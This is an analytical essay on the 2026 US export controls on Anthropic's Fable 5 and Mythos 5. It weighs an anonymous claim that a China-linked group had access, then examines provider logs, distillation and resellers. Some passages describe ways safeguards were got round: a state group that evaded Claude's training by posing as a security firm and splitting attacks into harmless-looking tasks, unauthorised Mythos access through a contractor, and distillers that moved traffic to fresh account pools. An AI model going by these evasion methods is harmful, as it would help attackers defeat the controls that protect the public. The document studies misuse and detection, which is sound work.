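Lutnick's letter doesn't establish whether anyone had already gained access to the models. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The government could have had this fear about the future whether or not anyone already had access. In another version of the story, published by iTnews under the same title, Lutnick warns of an "unacceptable risk". The phrase comes from the regulation,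 so he may have used it because the law required him to. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked for the factual basis of that finding (letter published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, 2026).

### How the claim changed in retelling

Within hours, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) said the group had used "the Mythos 5 model", with the caveat "if confirmed". Albergotti had described a model that Anthropic launched in April, which was Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 had been out for only three days when the order arrived. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so if the group had used Mythos Preview, the order did not name the model that had caused the worry.

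The next day, Nolan wrote in Fortune that Semafor had cited "unnamed sources", in the plural, and that officials suspected the group "had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered". Albergotti had not connected the group with the jailbreak. The change matters because a new classifier might stop a group that had jailbroken Fable 5 but would not stop one that had obtained Mythos, which Anthropic gave to its partners without cybersecurity safeguards.

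CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the White House may have acted "after intelligence suggested a China-linked group gained access". Semafor's earlier story mentions no intelligence. CyberMaterial's readers would reasonably assume that a spy agency had collected evidence, but Albergotti had said it was unclear how the White House knew.

The account had drifted furthest by 16 June, in the OECD's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. In this version the government acted "after discovering" that a South Korean telecom company with suspected Chinese ties "had unauthorized access". According to the press reports behind this part of the story, Anthropic had granted the access itself. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views,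 but a researcher counting entries in the database could miss the warning.

Anthropic's denial also became broader as it was repeated. In Albergotti's paraphrase, the spokesperson's denial covered only conversations "around the Fable jailbreak and export controls". Nolan left out that limit and wrote that the White House had not raised the matter in its conversations with the company. By 15 June, Hoefer was reporting that, according to Anthropic, the issue "was never raised". Later reports that officials had complained to Anthropic about a partner's ties to China would conflict with the broader denial but not with the original.

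In a smaller change, CyberScoop quoted the new classifier's block rate as "99.9%", where Anthropic had written "over 99%". Anyone can check that figure in Anthropic's post, but the China claim has no public source beyond what one person told a reporter.

Something similar happened to a claim about the National Security Agency. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* traces how the words "NSA confirms" spread online with the claim that Mythos had broken into classified American systems. The NSA had made no official statement. Senator Warner had recounted a general's remark that Mythos broke into almost all of the systems within hours, during an authorised exercise on government networks. The original speaker was named and the remark was about a real test, but people still turned it into official confirmation of a breach.

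### The South Korean telecom company

On 15 June, the Washington Post published a fuller account of the concern about China. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* says that the Post relied on two anonymous White House officials. According to them, Anthropic asked the government to approve a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, and later disclosed about 50 more. While checking the additions, officials found a South Korean telecom company that they suspected of having links to China. Financial News (2026) adds that Anthropic did not identify the new organisations for several days, and that the administration then began to consider export controls.

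Three days later, Duncan (2026) recalled in the Post, in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, that Anthropic had revoked the company's access and the administration had held off. On this account, officials had dealt with the telecom problem before Amazon's warning arrived, but the problem could still have influenced the order by making them less willing to trust Anthropic.

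Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* uses the Post's account to explain Semafor's claim. On this reading, Anthropic had simply given access to an organisation that the White House considered too close to China. That is plausible, and it would mean that the concern was a disagreement about a partner's business ties rather than a possible intrusion by an adversary. But neither Semafor's source nor the Post's officials are known to have linked the two accounts, and the government could have had two separate worries.

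The retellings also differ on which list the company was on. The Asia Business Daily and Gizmodo place it among the 50 or so additions. Financial News reports that officials found it on "the list submitted by Anthropic", which could mean the 111 names that the administration had already reviewed and approved. If so, the government's vetting would have failed as well as Anthropic's.

Everyone in this story had an interest in how it came out. The White House officials were defending an unpopular order. Gizmodo points out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, whose story shifted attention from Amazon's warning to Anthropic's handling of its partners. The Post disclosed his ownership and also reported Amazon's part, so his ownership is more a reason for care than for dismissing the story.

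The Post did not name the telecom company, and South Korea's three big operators all denied involvement to The Asia Business Daily. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, said it had never applied for access to Mythos, a claim Anthropic could easily confirm or contradict. KT based its denial on an internal review. SK Telecom had joined Project Glasswing earlier in June and did have access, but said that nobody had confirmed the anonymous claims and that there was no basis for linking it with China. SK Telecom therefore denied only the link to China, and the rest of the White House officials' description could still fit it.

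### Evidence since June

The later evidence is indirect. When the controls ended, 김 (2026) wrote in *미국 정부 앤트로픽 클로드 수출 통제 해제*, published in HuffPost's Korean edition, that major Korean companies would probably regain access, and the headline listed SK Telecom among those relieved. That would be surprising if Washington still thought the company was a channel to China, but the evidence is weak because Fable 5 was a public product and every Korean customer had lost access to it.

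In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described private Chinese fears of a closed American model that China could not access. This counts slightly against the claim that a Chinese spy agency had used Mythos. But if one had, few Chinese officials would know, and those who did would have good reason to act as if China had no access.

Other evidence makes access by a China-linked group more plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* covers documented use of Anthropic's models, which the company forbids in China. Anthropic's September misuse report describes one distillation case and no hacking with models of this class, but it depends on the company's monitoring, and Anthropic would look bad if it had missed a Chinese group among its partners.

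FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, puts the probability that a China-linked entity had meaningful access to Mythos before the order at roughly 20%. It assumes the telecom company was SK Telecom and is nearly certain that SK Telecom used the model. Most of its doubt is about whether SK Telecom counts as China-linked. FutureSearch mentions a past joint venture with China Unicom and a remaining stake worth about $17 million, but it found no public evidence that anyone had diverted the model to China. SK Telecom discovered a breach of its systems in 2025, so FutureSearch also considers whether Chinese hackers could have reached Mythos through them, but it thinks the few days of access left the hackers very little time.

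FutureSearch's 20% figure isn't further evidence on top of the press reports, because FutureSearch worked largely from them. The figure also depends on what the claim means. It should be much higher if a modest Chinese shareholding counts as a link, and lower if the claim refers to a group working for the Chinese state.

### What other anonymous reports got right

Hoefer wrote on 15 June that almost everything on the public record was secondhand, much of it from people with something at stake. Several of the main anonymous reports from that month turned out to be right.

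Unnamed sources first revealed Amazon's role. The Information reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House, and a person close to the White House told Albergotti that Amazon had given the warning about the jailbreak. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice. Anthropic later discussed Amazon's report publicly, which confirmed the report's existence and subject, but not what Jassy had said in private.

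On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cited an unnamed source in reporting the planned restriction of GPT-5.6. OpenAI confirmed the restriction the next day. Before the Axios report, The Information had described a memo on the subject from Altman to OpenAI's staff, in which he said he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later". The public got the model 13 days after the preview began.

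According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The anonymous reports were right about the event, but the extent of the government's power over it is still in dispute because a White House official later denied that OpenAI needed any permission.

Semafor was the first to report Lutnick's letter of 26 June, and Anthropic confirmed to Axios that it had received the notice. By the following day, Fortune (2026) had statements from Anthropic and from Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman.

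Each of these reports concerned dealings between the government and a company. Both sides knew what had happened, and the facts were bound to come out within days, so a reporter who got the story wrong would soon have had to correct it. But Semafor's claim about China concerns something a hidden group may have done. The group would not confirm it, Anthropic may not have known about it, and any officials with proof might have had good reasons to keep it secret.

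The record also leans towards success because it counts only reports that somebody could confirm or refute. It leaves out, for example, the conflicting accounts of whether Amodei refused to fix Fable 5. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to resolve the issue, while a White House official says "our hands were tied". Unnamed sources on both sides were describing their own side's conduct and motives, and no later event showed which was right.

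The track record is therefore good evidence that the reporters' sources knew about the government's decisions. Together with the Post's account from two White House officials, it also supports the narrower claim that officials suspected a China link, but it provides little evidence about whether the suspicion was correct.

### Grading a secondhand report

Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including a source's access to the information and possible motives and biases. Analysts must also separate what a source reported from their own conclusions. The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in that judgement. An analyst might consider an event unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement because there is only one source.

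A reader without access to secret files can apply a simpler version by asking how close the source was to the event, whether there are independent sources, what the source stood to gain, and whether anyone could check the claim.

| Criterion | A China-linked group used Mythos | Anthropic gave access to a telecom with suspected Chinese ties | The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
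| Closeness | Unknown: one person "familiar with the matter" | Fairly close: two White House officials | Very close: a memo from OpenAI's chief executive |
| Independence | One source | Two sources on the same side | The memo and a separate unnamed source |
| Interest | Unknown | Strong: the officials were defending the order | Mixed: OpenAI disliked the limits but had to explain them |
| Checkability | Poor: no name, date or method | Good for the access, poor for the "ties" | Excellent: OpenAI had to announce its plans within days |

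The China claim does worst on every criterion where the public knows enough to judge. It could still be true, but the Bureau of Industry and Security expects a written statement and corroboration from a company trying to show foreign availability, and one unnamed person's word would fall well short of that.

### Counting one source twice

Grading matters because a repeated claim feels better supported each time it appears. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator who has not yet read any news sees a 10% chance that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Suppose a report like Semafor's would appear 30% of the time if the group had access and 10% of the time if it did not. The report is then three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

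In 1,000 such situations, the group has access in 100, and the report appears in 30 of those. It also appears in 90 of the 900 without access. The group therefore has access in 30 of the 120 situations with a report, so the probability of access is now 25%.

If the investigator then reads Nolan's article and treats it as a second independent source, the same reasoning leaves 9 true cases and 9 false ones, and the probability becomes 50%. One more retelling would take it to 75%. Neither step adds evidence, because all the articles depend on the same unnamed person. Yet under Directive 203, a single repeat has moved the claim from "unlikely" (20% to 45%) to a "roughly even chance" (45% to 55%).

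The Post's account is harder to weigh. Its reporters had their own sources, so it does more than repeat Semafor's report, but those officials may have worked from the same information as Semafor's source. If the investigator decides that the Post's story is only one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the probability that the claim is true rises from 25% to 33%.

Evidence against the claim lowers its probability in the same way. If officials had known that a Chinese group was using Mythos, they might well have told Anthropic so that it could close the account. Suppose their silence in the June talks was half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That alone would lower the probability from 25% to about 14%. These ratios are all guesses, and another investigator could defend different ones, but writing them down shows where two people disagree.

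### What the claim would change

Suppose the China-linked group would have made 100 attacks during the 18 days of the control, succeeding 20% of the time with Mythos and 5% of the time with the best substitute. If the group had access on 12 June, shutting it out prevented 15 successful attacks. If it had no access and no prospect of any, the order prevented none. Counting one source twice, and so raising the probability of access from 25% to 50%, doubles the expected benefit of the order from 3.75 successful attacks prevented to 7.5.

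The calculation assumes that the group still had access when the order arrived. If the group was the telecom company, Anthropic had already revoked its access, so there was none left for the order to cut off. The government could still claim some credit, because officials had been considering controls and that threat may have led Anthropic to revoke access.

Prior access would also be evidence that the earlier restrictions were less effective. Project Glasswing restricted access to Mythos to keep it away from attackers. One bad partner among more than 150 would not make the project useless, but it would suggest that a determined group can get onto a list of approved users or use the account of somebody on it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June relied on another such list, so the same finding would lower the estimate of how many attackers that arrangement kept out and make a complete shutdown look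 more valuable.

If the claim is false, the order loses one of its better justifications, though it could still have kept out people who had not yet tried to gain access. Anthropic's vetting would also look more reliable, so a legal control on Mythos 5 could add less, because most of the people it was meant to exclude would have had no access anyway.

### What officials may be unable to publish

The best defence of the government's silence is that officials may have evidence they can't publish. If an informant or an intercepted message had revealed Chinese use of Mythos, announcing it could have exposed the informant or led the group to change how it communicated. Officials might also have hesitated to tell Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon at the time. Outsiders would then see what they saw in June: an unexplained letter, an anonymous remark about suspicions, and a company statement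 that nobody had mentioned China in the talks.

The lack of official confirmation is weak evidence against the claim. If officials would stay silent whether or not they had proof, their silence shouldn't change the claim's probability. Hints that secret evidence exists are likewise weak evidence for the claim, because officials with only a suspicion could drop them as easily as officials with proof, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

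The government did discuss parts of the case. Sacks publicly explained the order as a response to a jailbreak, and unnamed officials described the telecom problem to the Post. People who choose which parts of a secret case to reveal are likely to reveal the parts that help them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Politico's account that officials felt they had "proof" during their calls with Amodei. "Proof" referred to Amazon's findings, which Anthropic and Moussouris were both able to read, so the account doesn't show that officials had any hidden proof about China.

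The government's later actions are mixed evidence for the claim that a Chinese group gained access to Mythos 5 through a partner. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, which fits a worry about who was using it. But four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had trained a classifier for Fable 5 that had no bearing on access to Mythos. If officials had solid evidence of the Chinese group's access, they must have been satisfied by then that the problem was under control, perhaps because of promises or checks they did not disclose.

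Some people outside the executive branch could examine secret evidence without publishing it. Members of the congressional intelligence committees receive classified briefings, and judges can read classified documents in private, but neither group is known to have made a public finding on this claim. The letter had not gone through interagency review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the calls with Amodei, according to the IAPP, but that is a much weaker check than having another department test the evidence.

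Officials can also publish a conclusion without its sources. In January 2017, American intelligence agencies released an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election with their judgements and their confidence in them, but withheld most of the underlying evidence. Commerce could similarly say whether it believes or only suspects that a China-linked group used Mythos, which version of the model was involved, and whether the access had ended before 12 June. The last point matters most for efficacy, because the order could only have cut the group off if it still had access that day. Officials could reasonably refuse to release some of this, since even a date might tell the group how the government had caught it.

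## Records of use: who gets access despite restrictions

A company that hosts a model can log every account and request, so it should be able to see from its records who gains access despite the restrictions. This would help estimate the share of targeted actors who really lose access, which is one factor in calculating how much a restriction denies them. That share was close to 100% while Anthropic had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off for everyone. It is much less certain for narrower restrictions, such as Anthropic's ban on use from China or a list of approved partners, because these work only if the company can tell users apart.

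### What a provider can see

In June Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A provider can usually see an account's contact details, its payment method, the IP address of each request, and the text of requests and answers. None of these reveals citizenship. In these records, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco looks much like an American one, and an American travelling in Asia may look foreign.

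Business customers are harder still to sort. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies affected by the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, notes that employees often reach a model indirectly, through internal tools or autonomous agents that send requests over the API. The provider then sees the customer's account, but only the employer knows who is using the tool.

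Thieves can also pass as legitimate customers. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests appeared to come from a customer in good standing until someone noticed the pattern.

A provider can infer much more by looking across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company linked accounts to particular Chinese AI developers through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and details of the requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their platforms. Such evidence can justify a ban after weeks of activity, but it gives a provider little help in deciding whether to accept a new customer.

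### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. But in mid-September 2025 it found a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people mainly chose targets and approved important steps. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

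The group got past the model's training as well as the ban on China. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic eventually detected them because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts as it identified them and notified victims.

This is good evidence that a regional ban doesn't keep out a determined state group. We can learn little from it about how often such a ban fails, because nobody knows how many other groups tried and gave up, or got in undetected. Anthropic gives the date it detected the campaign but not the date the campaign began, so outsiders also can't tell how long detection took.

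The figures also don't show how much the group gained from Claude. The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic could see only Claude's part in the operation and didn't estimate how well the group would have done with another model.

The September report also describes a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic connects with the espionage actor known as Midnight Blizzard. The group's plans and operations targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents the findings as Anthropic's allegations, which is fair because nobody outside the company can check the logs.

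### The distillation campaigns

The largest numbers concern distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and the model's answer). In September, Anthropic named seven developers, including the original three, and published much larger counts for some of them.

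| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
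| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, twelve times the February total. The increase is not a reliable measure of growth in distillation, because Anthropic strengthened its detection tools in the meantime and the counts cover different periods. The counts also include traffic that served customers as well as supplying training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot were secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period.

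The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how much access a ban removes. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool and apparently lost little access.

Restrictions seem to have worked better on the strongest models. Anthropic says it saw no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, but after the cyber safeguards spoiled the results, it gave up and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model.

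OpenAI made similar accusations in a February memo to the House committee on China. It said that people linked to DeepSeek had disguised where their requests came from and written code to collect answers automatically. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that the memo also described networks of unauthorised resellers and suggested that OpenAI's attempts to block distillation hadn't ended it. Just Security takes the memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account. The memo does support that account to some extent, because each company was looking at its own logs, but both companies compete with the same Chinese developers and have the same reason to want action against them.

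Anthropic openly supports export controls, and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. The three developers it accused that month had not responded when TechInformed reported the story. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American campaign against distillation as a sign of unease about China's progress in AI. That may be the motive, but the analysis doesn't contradict the counts.

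Distillation is also one of the easier violations to spot. At the peak of its activity, Alibaba was sending nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account. An attacker who wants help with a single exploit might send a few dozen requests and never return. A provider's success at catching distillers is therefore weak evidence that it can catch hackers.

### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

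When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited access to more than 40 approved organisations, according to Tech Brew (2026). Members of a private group on the chat service Discord told Bloomberg that they got in the same day. Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member's work for an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in, and that the group had used the model continuously and still had access.

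Yellow's *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed* records that the evidence comes from one source inside the group, who backed it up with screenshots and a live demonstration. This is better evidence than most secondhand reports, because a reporter could watch the model answer. The claim that the group never used the model for cyberattacks is much harder to check. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence of an effect on its own systems.

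If the account is right, hobbyists got past Anthropic's tightest access restriction on its first day, and the public knows only because one of them talked to a journalist. A foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet, so the case makes the suspected China-linked access to Mythos somewhat easier to believe, though it isn't evidence that such access happened. It also makes Anthropic's statement that it has seen no attempts to distil the Mythos models less reassuring. Anthropic can report only the attempts it notices, and it may not have noticed this group until Bloomberg contacted the company.

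### Resold access

Many people who can't open an account with an American provider buy access from someone who can. A House Foreign Affairs Committee report, as summarised by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that Chinese users and companies kept their access through intermediaries after American developers tightened their controls. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, writing in ChinaTalk in May 2026, found that the customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies.

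If bans had made Claude scarce in China, resellers should be able to charge more than Anthropic does. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that Qian found some charging as little as 10% of the official price. But part of the discount comes from using stolen credentials, selling customers' conversations as training data, and secretly supplying a different model. When resellers substitute another model, the low price doesn't show that Claude is easy to get.

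In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often buyers get the model they pay for. The researchers, most of them at the CISPA research centre in Germany, first looked at 92 projects that used commercial language models, drawn from two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 relied on an unofficial reseller. Starting from those 21, they identified 17 resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers. They tested three of these resellers closely by sending the same questions to the resold and official versions of several models.

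Of 24 resold models, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from the way it answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A failed test doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model, but the gap in exam scores means customers weren't getting the official product's performance. An investigator who counted all these buyers as having access to the named model would overstate how badly a restriction had failed.

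The study covered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek but none from Anthropic. Other samples give very different results. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), a company research brief, found signs of a swapped model at only 10 of 171 resale services, and repeated signs at two. The two projects used different tests and samples, so neither result describes the whole market.

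Other researchers have measured unofficial access without relying on providers. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted 513 open-source projects that repackage free AI services, 93% of them created in 2026. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,667 people in China who regularly get around state censorship, some of them to reach services such as ChatGPT. A survey can find people whom no provider has caught, but government hackers are unlikely to respond to one. Habib and colleagues also recruited through online communities devoted to avoiding censorship, and warn that their respondents are probably more skilled and motivated than most. The responses date from late 2024 and early 2025.

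### Why a count of bans can mislead

A provider can count only the violations it detects. The number of accounts it bans is roughly

Bans = forbidden accounts × share detected

and outsiders see only the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 1,000 forbidden accounts one year and 2,000 the next. Two different histories fit.

| | First year | Second year, if detection improved | Second year, if evasion grew |
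|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden accounts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share detected | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Accounts banned | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Accounts still in use | 9,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 |

The company would publish the same figure in both histories, even though the restriction is working slightly better than before in the first and failing twice as badly in the second.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic staff members Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated each account's risk and found that the share at medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their work is becoming more dangerous, but accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

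Better detection could in principle account for the entire rise in the share of riskier accounts among those banned. Even with the same mix of attackers, the share would have gone from 33% to 56% if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the others. Guru and colleagues point out that the banned users also shifted from writing malware to working inside networks they had already entered. That shift could reflect a real change in behaviour, or Anthropic could have learned to recognise that kind of work.

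Anthropic also chose the 832 accounts from those it had banned because it knew enough about what each user had done, so users who did little, or hid it well, are more likely to be missing. The hand-picked cases in the September report are even less representative.

A drop in bans would be just as ambiguous. It might mean that fewer people were breaking the rules, that rule-breakers had become better at hiding, or that they had moved to models running on their own machines, as Gomes expects. In the last case, the provider's records would improve even though these people were still using AI models.

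### How to make the records usable

The share of violations that a provider detects is unknown. The most direct way to estimate it is for an outside auditor to open test accounts that imitate forbidden users, without telling the provider's detection team, and count how many the provider bans. In the invented example, 200 test accounts a year would lead to about 20 bans in the first year. In the second year, they would lead to about 40 if detection had improved, but still about 20 if evasion had grown. Dividing the number of real accounts banned by the detection rate would then give the total number of forbidden accounts.

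The estimate depends on how well the auditor's test accounts imitate real forbidden users. If intelligence services hide better than the test accounts do, the audit will overestimate the detection rate and underestimate the number of forbidden accounts. The auditor would also need separate tests for distillers, casual users and hackers, because a provider probably catches them at very different rates.

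No provider appears to have published a detection rate from planted accounts. The nearest equivalent is a test by Zhang and colleagues, who bought access from resellers as ordinary customers would and checked what they received. They were testing the resellers, not whether OpenAI or Google noticed.

Data from two providers can be enough to estimate how many networks of fraudulent accounts go undetected, without any test accounts. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose one company finds 60 networks, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second company has found half of the first company's 60. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 50 are half of all the networks, so there are about 100. The two companies have found 80 between them, so they have missed about 20.

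This works only if each company finds networks independently. If both catch the same careless operators and miss the same careful ones, the estimate of 100 is too low. Sharing tips also spoils the calculation, because the lists then overlap for reasons other than each company's own detection. Companies could avoid this by recording what they have found before sharing tips.

Companies already share some data, though mainly to catch violators. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic working together against distillation, with the Frontier Model Forum involved. Anthropic passes technical warning signs to other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The White House committed in April to share its intelligence about distillation with American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses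 China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. None of these arrangements is known to have produced a public estimate of how much distillation the companies miss.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) recommended in Senate testimony more sharing of threat intelligence and more help for companies in monitoring misuse, because both are useful against threats other than distillation. She also warned that some measures against distillation could backfire by making American companies less competitive or by drawing resources away from more important threats.

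Independent auditors with access to the logs could review a random sample of accounts that the provider had not flagged, to see how many it should have banned. They could also check a sample of bans for mistakes, since wrongful bans inflate the count. And they could apply one definition of a violation throughout, so that the counts from February and September could be compared. The auditors, or someone they trust, would have to read customers' conversations.

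### Identity checks and their costs

A provider could also try to prevent forbidden access by requiring proof of identity. Anthropic can require it when it sees signs of resale or of an account run from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that users in China often complain of being suspended without warning, even after taking precautions.

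To enforce an order like Lutnick's, Anthropic would need proof of nationality from everyone who wanted to use the model, including Americans, and not only from people it found suspicious. Its business customers would have to collect the same proof from their staff and sort colleagues in the same office by citizenship.

Such checks also make identity data worth stealing. Qian found that every new barrier, from phone verification to live biometric checks, has produced an industry for evading it, which now includes harvesting other people's biometric data. Someone whose face or passport is used to open a stranger's account may never find out, and can't change their face as they could a password. Stricter checks may therefore give a provider more verified customers without making it much surer who they are.

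Monitoring also intrudes on people's privacy. When Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's investigators could see that someone was tracking one person through hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. They could also see working passwords for a Russian government database. The senders thought they were using a Chinese model. The investigators learned something useful about distillation by examining the private data of people who had never agreed to deal with Anthropic.

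People in China who use foreign services to get around censorship may depend on anonymity for their safety. Habib and colleagues found that these users already take risks by giving personal details to unknown operators and paying through channels the government can monitor. A passport check would force them to reveal more or lose access, while a state-backed group could use somebody else's documents.

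Checks are much less intrusive when few people are entitled to access. If a model is restricted to about a hundred institutions, each can vouch for its own staff, and nobody else has to show a passport. The provider still depends on the security of every partner and contractor, which is how the Discord group got access.

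## Before-and-after comparisons: what changed when access was cut

A provider's records can help show who lost access to a model. To find out what difference the loss made, an investigator has to compare those people with similar people who kept access, both before and after the cut. When a government or an accident decides who loses access, and not the researcher, the result is called a natural experiment. The usual calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is

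Effect of the cut = change among people who lost access − change among people who kept it

Suppose programmers in one country publish 10% less software in the week after a ban, while programmers in a neighboring country publish 4% less because a holiday is coming. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, the ban accounts for a drop of about 6 percentage points. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the ban, so they check whether the two groups followed similar trends before it.

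### Italy's ChatGPT ban of 2023

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The chatbot was four months old and far weaker than the models in the June 2026 dispute. The ban lasted about four weeks and applied only in Italy, so programmers in neighbouring countries were a natural comparison group.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. They looked mainly at releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, about half the average of 2.4%. The effect disappeared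 over the next three working days.

Many Italians seem to have spent those days looking for a way around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky inferred that programmers lost time finding workarounds and then went back to work as before, though the researchers could not observe individuals doing this.

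The estimated 50% drop in releases is uncertain. Given the study's margin of error, the true drop could have been anywhere from about 9% to 91%. Releases were also the only one of four measures to fall significantly, and total activity on GitHub didn't change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and broader measures of output. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, although Italians closed about a third fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users became roughly 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code and they couldn't tell.

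*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and reached a different result. Losing ChatGPT reduced the study's measure of productivity by 6.4%, and less experienced programmers depended on it most. Bonabi and colleagues argue that the earlier study's four days were too few to capture work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But over a longer period, it is also more likely that something else will affect users in Italy and not those in France or Portugal.

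Three analyses of the same ban found a drop of half, no overall change, and a drop of 6.4%. The researchers had a clear comparison group and public data on thousands of people, and they were measuring ordinary work, which is much easier to count than cyberattacks.

### Why June 2026 was a poor experiment

Lutnick's letter, as written, would have cut off only foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, leaving Americans as a comparison group. Anthropic's shutdown cut off everyone, so there was no such group. Peter Swire, a former adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, told *Scientific American* that officials' real goal was "to block use by everyone, Americans included" (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*).

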